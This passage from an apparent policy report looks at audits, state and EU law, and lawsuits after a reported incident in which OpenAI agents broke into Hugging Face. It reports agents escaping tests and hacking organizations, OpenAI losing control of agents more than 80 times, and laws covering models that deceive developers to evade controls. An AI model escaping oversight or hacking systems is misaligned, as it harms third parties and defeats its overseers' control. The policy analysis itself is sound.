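The outside review of the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented example of a company opening its internal records. On July 29, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three researchers, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, study how its agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

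OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already suggested for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behavior.

The researchers received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 records that it had selected, and a review that ended after two days would have relied on that selection. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 records chosen by a simple search. The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in the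 new records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. Because many of the records had small gaps, they captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

METR was open about what the team could not check:

- It could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and closed to its own researchers too.
- It could not search OpenAI's systems, only ask for data.
- It could not read all the records, so AI agents did much of the reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. They made errors that the team took some time to catch, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.
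- It had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm its claims.

The review's scope excluded decisions by people at OpenAI, so the researchers did not examine why staff let the test continue on June 27, why they restarted testing on July 7, or whether anyone told the safety committee. The review therefore independently supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not its account of how staff responded, which the Foundation's directors and the attorneys general need at least as much. In the terms of the table above, the researchers had some of the records used in a months-long audit, but less than a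 week on site to study them.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR said that, apart from the removals marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR took no fee, so an evaluator that depends on fees will probably feel this pressure more.

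METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted much greater access and editorial independence, like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board when it investigates air crashes. METR has also asked for more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models and study their training data.

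### Who should pay the auditor?

Financial auditors routinely read companies' most sensitive records without leaking them, so confidentiality need not rule out AI audits. Financial auditing has a less encouraging record on independence. After Enron, US law still left companies paying for their own audits. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion turned out to be missing, although its auditor had approved its accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues cite both cases as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

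One proposal would hold AI auditors to rules that are common in finance. Their pay would not depend on their findings, lead auditors would own no shares in the company, and people who move between the audit firm and the company would have to wait before working on an audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw a negative conclusion, as a financial auditor does when records are missing.

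Financial auditors' independence comes into question when a single client supplies more than about 10% or 15% of their fees. This rule is hard to apply to AI auditing, because a firm that audited only five AI companies, each paying the same, would get 20% of its fees from each.

Someone other than the audited company could pay for audits, such as insurers, business customers or a regulator that collects a levy from the industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend one payment model, but wanted progress by the end of 2026, before client payment becomes established. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, that could gain work from wider auditing. This is a reason to discount their enthusiasm for audits, but not their criticism of how evaluators are paid.

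Even an auditor paid from a public fund would need the company's permission to enter, unless the law gave the auditor a right of access.

### Proposals for mandatory audits

In 2025, California came close to requiring outside audits of AI developers. Its law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that a draft would have required outside audits of their compliance starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement.

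After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling for stronger rules under SB 53, including independent audits and controls for shutting models down, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI had once opposed the law, and the break-in had not triggered the law's reporting requirements, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

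Audits would cost OpenAI several million dollars a year, which is tiny compared with its quarterly losses but would be a heavier burden for a smaller rival. OpenAI could also have bound itself to outside evaluations without a new law, because California can penalize it for breaking the safety framework it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input", while its older framework provides for outside evaluations.

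In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditors that OpenAI had supported. SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, lets the state recognize "independent verification organizations", which must have relevant expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. Sen. McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The laws should make it easier to tell good auditors from poor ones, but a voluntary scheme mostly attracts companies that already accept scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with outside evaluators for years, while Brundage and colleagues found Meta, Mistral and xAI less consistent.

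Anthropic has proposed going further, in a June plan quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill. Developers of advanced AI would have to engage an independent evaluator, answer its reasonable questions, and give it their most capable models and an unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish its own review and could criticize the developer freely as long as it didn't disclose confidential information. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

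Those terms would have removed most of OpenAI's control over METR's report. The developer would still choose its evaluator, though, and financial auditing has long had the same problem.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about systems that auditors don't sample, so Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for staff to report concerns, and even cash rewards, as a check on companies that withhold information from auditors. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from the most capable models, and the attorney general can seek penalties from companies that break the law, according to Governor Newsom's office (2025). Members of the public can also report possible safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Transformer argued that without the audits, catching a company that broke its own safety promises would depend almost entirely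 on an insider speaking up.

Insiders have reasons to stay quiet. Many own shares that would lose value in a scandal. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff also risked losing shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after press reports and said it had never enforced them.

Legal protection helps employees who recognize a danger but fear punishment for reporting it. It would probably have done little before the Hugging Face break-in. The staff who noticed the early warnings each had part of the evidence and did not realize how serious the warnings were. There is no public sign that anyone silenced them. An auditor with access to all their records would have had a better chance of connecting the warnings.

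## Rules that apply before release

An auditor or whistleblower who thinks an AI company has acted dangerously needs a standard to judge it by. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act supply most of that standard. These laws require a developer to assess the dangers, write down how it manages them and report serious accidents, but they don't require it to get a government's permission before releasing a model.

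| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the strictest duties | More than 10^25 training operations | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California |
| What the developer produces | Technical documentation, risk assessment, safety framework, report on each model | Public safety framework, public report with each release, regular summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California, plus a statement of ownership |
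| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Who receives confidential reports | European Commission's AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Status | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

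### Which models the laws cover

All three laws use the amount of computation used in training as a rough measure of what a model can do, partly because a developer can estimate it in advance. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the Swiss model Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 6 × 10^24 operations, below every threshold. A model with a trillion parameters and the same data would need about 9 × 10^25, so it would face the EU's strictest duties but not those of either state.

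In Europe, a general-purpose AI model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The states apply a fixed computing threshold and then consider the company's size. Under the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties than a smaller one. Affiliates' revenue counts toward this figure, so a small lab that belongs to a very large company is treated as large.

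### The European duties

A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must normally keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, including by attacking its safeguards. The developer must then reduce any risks found, secure the model and report serious incidents.

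In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that details how developers can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the European market. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen.

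In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026 postpone the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but do not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

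### California and New York

A large developer in California must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents and the risks of using its models internally. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them.

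California exempts some of the most useful information, including incident reports and summaries of internal risks, from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information about incidents every year, starting in January 2027. Only a handful of companies could be included, so the office may have to leave out many details to keep them anonymous.

The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger California's reporting duty, probably because the law defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out the behavior. A lawyer could argue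 that this exception does not apply because OpenAI designed its tests to measure hacking, not escape, but the company would still have had to judge that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

The bill that became New York's final RAISE Act, published in January (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same definition of an incident as California's law. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is therefore shorter than California's but covers no more incidents. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by postponing a conclusion. New York also requires the regulator's agreement for a developer to report on internal risks less often than every three months, whereas California lets developers set their own reasonable schedule.

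Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York instead set up a specialist office that can write further rules and charges large developers fees to cover its costs, so companies pay for supervision without choosing their supervisor. The Illinois legislature went further on audits by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits. That requirement is the bill's main distinguishing feature, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

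### Can Washington override the states?

No federal statute overrides these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law can override conflicting state rules. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor an agency can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

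Federal pressure has influenced some states anyway. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican's bill on safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee unanimously but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

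The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and would require safety plans, incident reports and, for the largest developers, assessments by independent organizations that the government licenses. The July version would also have barred states from adding their own obligations in these areas.

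On November 19 Trahan proposed making the bill a floor, so that states could keep stricter laws. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour rule would still apply under a floor but would probably be overridden by a single national standard. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet accepted the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her office has not released the full text, so American developers should expect to follow the state laws in 2027.

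### How OpenAI's promises changed when they became law

OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as critical under its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework* and points to four differences.

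| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the highest danger level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable; no duty to halt development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
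| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's written justification |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers powerful internal agents, and critical models during development | Covers some internal use, for the risk that a model evades oversight |

The loss on outside testing is small because OpenAI had always kept the right to decide when a test was warranted. The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already said that the voluntary policy "isn't much of a commitment". In both documents, company leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

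The most important difference between the two documents is that only the voluntary policy stops development when a model reaches the top level of hacking ability. Both describe that level in almost identical words, as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In the legal document, that level is the third tier in a table, and OpenAI attaches no automatic consequence to it.

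OpenAI's handling of Astra shows why this difference could matter. The company restarted its largest training run and announced Astra's upcoming release before it had updated the policy. It could argue that it had specified the safeguards outside the policy, and critics could reply that the policy required written standards first. The legal document would have given California no enforceable promise to halt.

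The legal document is broader than the voluntary policy in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, and several forms of losing control of a model. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe, whereas the voluntary policy's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, so this extra coverage adds few binding requirements so far.

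OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. This reasonably explains why a second document exists, but not why OpenAI left the promise to halt out of the document that regulators can enforce.

A likely reason is that SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework but sets no minimum for how strict the framework must be. Each additional promise therefore gives the state another way to penalize the company, and OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its framework. The law does not require outside testing. It requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" using third parties, and the phrase "may solicit" counts as a description. New York requires a detailed account of how the developer "handles"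 the same subjects, which gives its regulator a slightly stronger basis for enforcement.

The voluntary policy is still partly within the law's reach. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI advertised its promise to halt while ignoring it, California could try to use this clause. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A stricter law could backfire by leading OpenAI to make the new version vaguer, unless the law also set minimum standards.

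### Do the rules take account of legal form?

The three laws treat hybrid and ordinary companies almost alike. California requires a description of "internal governance practices" but not of who can overrule a safety decision. New York comes closer, because a large developer must file a statement of its owners before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private company must list everyone who holds 5% or more or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only those who hold at least 50%.

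This rule reveals little about who controls the companies with the most unusual structures. OpenAI would have to name its Foundation and Microsoft while it is private, but not after a stock market listing. Anthropic is already listed, and nobody owns half its shares. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits, so Anthropic might not have to name it. The disclosure would also leave out the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. xAI would name SpaceX, which is already publicly known to own it.

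OpenAI's legal framework also assigns responsibility to ordinary subsidiaries. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with SB 53, and the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiaries' directors, so the Irish board is unlikely to be more independent than the parent's leadership. OpenAI gives the Safety and Security Committee material changes "for oversight", which does not require the committee's approval, although its separate contract may give it more power.

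The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of these laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), licensed assessors would examine a very large developer's governance, safety plans and safeguards, and would see unredacted material. An assessor could then ask who can overrule the safety staff. How useful the answer was would depend on whether the government told assessors to look for real power or only to check that a committee exists.

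### Should the law require independent control?

The argument that corporate structure matters is strongest where the law leaves a decision to the company. Under all three laws, the developer mostly sets its own danger thresholds and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two companies could publish the same framework and make opposite decisions about the same model, depending on who had the final say.

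McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest several ways to favor companies with stronger governance. Regulators could inspect these companies' safety tests less often. Governments could prefer them for contracts, or set up a nongovernmental organization that gives them access to patents and other intellectual property. At the extreme, a federal regulator could license AI developers and refuse a license to any company without an approved structure. The regulator could also appoint one or two directors or observers to each board, which would give it inside information without control.

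Proposals for lighter inspection of companies with certain structures assume that officials know which structures work. McDonnell and Rozenshtein admit that the evidence on OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures is inconclusive, and events since they wrote in 2024 have weakened the case for lighter inspection. A regulator that had relaxed its checks on OpenAI because a nonprofit controlled it would have done so shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. Any company could also set up a trust and appoint friends to run it, so the regulator would still have to judge each overseer's independence.

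Rules that apply regardless of legal form would cover Google and Meta, which will not become hybrids. A sensible compromise would let developers choose their legal form but require certain oversight powers. Every large developer would name a body that can stop a release or an internal test. The developer would disclose who appoints, pays and can dismiss the body's members, and would give them incident reports and their own staff. OpenAI's committee can already halt a release but has no known staff, so it would meet part of this standard. Google DeepMind would at least have to explain its arrangements, which outsiders cannot determine.

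The rule would add little cost for a company that already has such a body. The public would learn who made the decision, which they will not learn from New York's list of owners, but the rule would not ensure that the body's members are brave or competent.

### Objections to regulating before release

Critics object, with some reason, that lawmakers cannot write good rules for dangers they do not yet understand. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users later find ways to get more out of the model. It dropped persuasion from its voluntary policy in 2025 and now thinks monitoring after release is usually a better defense against manipulation than testing beforehand. A statute that listed compulsory tests could soon require the wrong ones.

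The current laws avoid much of this problem by letting companies choose their tests and by providing for revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and New York's new office can write regulations. A fixed computing threshold could still miss a dangerous model that took less computation to train. According to SB 53's own findings, smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Letting companies choose their own standards also allows them to choose easy ones.

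The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to these particular laws. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warns that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

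That estimate covers state AI laws in general, 131 of which passed in 2025. The rules for frontier developers apply to very few firms. OpenAI takes in $500 million in under a week. A startup that adapts someone else's model is not a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. If a graphics chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that much training costs about $140 million. A company that can afford that can also afford to write a safety plan, and a $1 million audit would add less than 1% to the training cost.

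Critics worry that large companies will entrench themselves by supporting rules their challengers cannot meet. OpenAI gave them some reason for suspicion in June 2026, when it published a plan, examined in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, to turn the laws of California, New York and Illinois into a federal framework. But the strictest duties fall on the incumbents, and a challenger faces few of them until its revenue passes $500 million. The danger would be greater if companies needed a federal license to develop AI, because established companies would then have a reason to lobby over who received one.

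Influence over the content of the rules is a more immediate problem. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that companies may capture their regulators, especially when few outsiders understand the technology, and that governments eager for military uses of AI may not want to restrain it. They add that developers can move abroad. The EU's rules partly address this by applying to any model offered on the European market, wherever the developer is based. New York's duty to file a statement also covers companies that only operate a model in the state.

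## Investigations, fines and liability after harm

A developer that breaks these rules, or whose model hurts someone, may face action from a regulator, a state attorney general or an injured person. By December 2026 OpenAI faced all three. Most of the government cases that year arose from the Hugging Face break-in or ChatGPT's effects on young users, and many of the private suits concern ChatGPT's conversations with people in distress.

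### What each enforcer can demand

| Law | Enforcer | Largest fine | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Two public allegations against OpenAI, no known penalty |
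| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California Unfair Competition Law | State attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation | Suit against OpenAI |
| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | State attorney general | $10,000 per violation | Suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman |
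| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually none for a first offense; over $50,000 per breach of an earlier order | Demands for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |

The EU reserves a higher fine, 7% of turnover or €35 million, for banned uses of AI such as social scoring. Older American consumer laws set small fines per violation, but a court decides how many violations there were, and a misleading statement that reached a million people may count as many violations.

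### Europe and the research exemption

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models, and order it to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the company its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

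The first use of these powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped from tests. Anthropic's Claude broke into three organizations after a testing partner, Irregular, mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Claude mostly exploited weak passwords and poorly protected services, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received replies on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests.

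The companies' best defense may be that the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this puts the escaped models outside the Commission's authority. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official responded that the Act does not apply during testing but starts to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

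The official's argument has a gap, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it to customers, and nobody supplied OpenAI's prototype to anyone. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them as well as from selling them. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do this. But Article 55 applies to models a company already offers in Europe, so the Commission may have to show that OpenAI's risk assessment for a released model should have covered its internal tests. If the companies win, European officials will have little power over internal testing, the stage at which OpenAI's worst known accident happened.

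### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC, which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, served demands on OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026, seeking documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand is more than 50 pages long, and the agency also intends to make senior executives testify under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. When Keith (2026) reported on the investigation in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

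These demands can compel a company to hand over records that METR's researchers could only request. The FTC has less power to punish. It normally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so most cases end in an order that the company agrees to obey, often for 20 years. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because it had broken an order from 2012. A settlement with OpenAI would probably work the same way, and the company could face a large fine if it broke the order.

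FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when cybersecurity tests they set up lead to real hacks. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The chairman cannot create the rule himself, so Congress or the courts would have to adopt it.

### California's lawsuit

California moved faster. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and issued a subpoena around the start of October covering the break-in and other cybersecurity incidents, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16.

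In his consumer protection claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public robust monitoring and secure, isolated testing environments while it removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs that agents had escaped. His other claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. California argues that the danger to businesses and institutions outweighs the social value of testing in this way, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

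OpenAI told the state that, by its own count, it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Agents have also escaped at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but that does not answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. A drawback of suing after the fact is that a company that logs every lost agent has more to disclose to prosecutors than one that keeps poor records.

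The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled Californians. In a 2022 case with a large count, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

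Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, though a prototype that OpenAI never sold may not have earned any. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money, since OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it defied the order. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

### Why SB 53 has done so little

SB 53 was written for dangers like these, but Bonta's main claims rest on older, broader laws. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February, it said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with a high hacking risk, without following its own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). In September, it said OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its latest models, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law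 with latest model releases*).

Private groups cannot take such complaints to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek its penalties. He could win at most $1 million per violation, and OpenAI takes in that much revenue about every 13 minutes at its latest quarterly rate. The law's publication requirements are more useful than its penalties, because the state can compare a company's written promises with its conduct.

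### Injured users in court

An injured person can sue without waiting for a regulator. Michael Lines sued OpenAI in San Francisco in June 2026, using most of the available legal theories, according to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Under strict product liability, he has to show that ChatGPT's design was defective or its warnings inadequate, and that this harmed him. He doesn't have to show that OpenAI was careless, as he does for negligence. He also claims "negligent undertaking", which applies when someone takes on a protective task and does it badly.

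Many of the other suits involve deaths. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Kristie Carrier of New Brunswick, Canada, blames ChatGPT's design for the death of her daughter Alice. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that more than 30 suits concern a February mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province has also sued, accusing OpenAI of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI calls the shooting a tragedy and says it has since strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards.

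Product liability law developed around objects such as cars and drugs, so plaintiffs suing over chatbots first have to persuade courts that a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, in an important early ruling for such plaintiffs, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its replies. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the replies were protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

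In May 2025, a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because it warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, argues that OpenAI's advertisements leave out any such warning.

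Causation is the hardest thing for families to prove. A defendant can argue that a suicide or shooting was someone else's decision, influenced by illness, weapons and other factors. Families therefore need evidence that a particular design choice made the harm more likely. Florida's complaint, as summarized by PPC Land (2026), gives them some. OpenAI allegedly cut months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model to about a week so that it could launch a day before a Google event. In April 2025, OpenAI itself said the model had become overly supportive in a disingenuous way.

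The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. It imposes strict liability for death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

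ChatGPT has been on sale in Europe for years, so its older versions fall outside the directive. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and the courts will have to decide whether putting a new model in the same app is a substantial modification.

### When the company fails first

People who win claims against an AI company may still be unable to collect. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, but a court still has to approve the bid.

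Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against the company. Lenders with collateral collect first, followed by the lawyers running the bankruptcy and certain wages and taxes. Injured people without a special claim are paid after them, alongside suppliers. The buyer in this kind of sale normally takes over the business without its old debts, so the app can keep running while the people it hurt seek payment from what remains.

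Suppose the sale brings in $32 million, earlier claims use up $12 million, and the remaining creditors are owed $200 million. (The last two figures are invented.) Those creditors would get 10 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would receive $500,000. Insurance may add something, and a richer co-defendant such as Google may add much more. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hire back its founders, and much of that money went to buying out investors.

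OpenAI is far larger, but it also loses money, and it has promised its suppliers around $750 billion. If it failed, the suppliers' claims for broken contracts could rank equally with injured users' claims and be much larger.

### Does the maximum fine deter?

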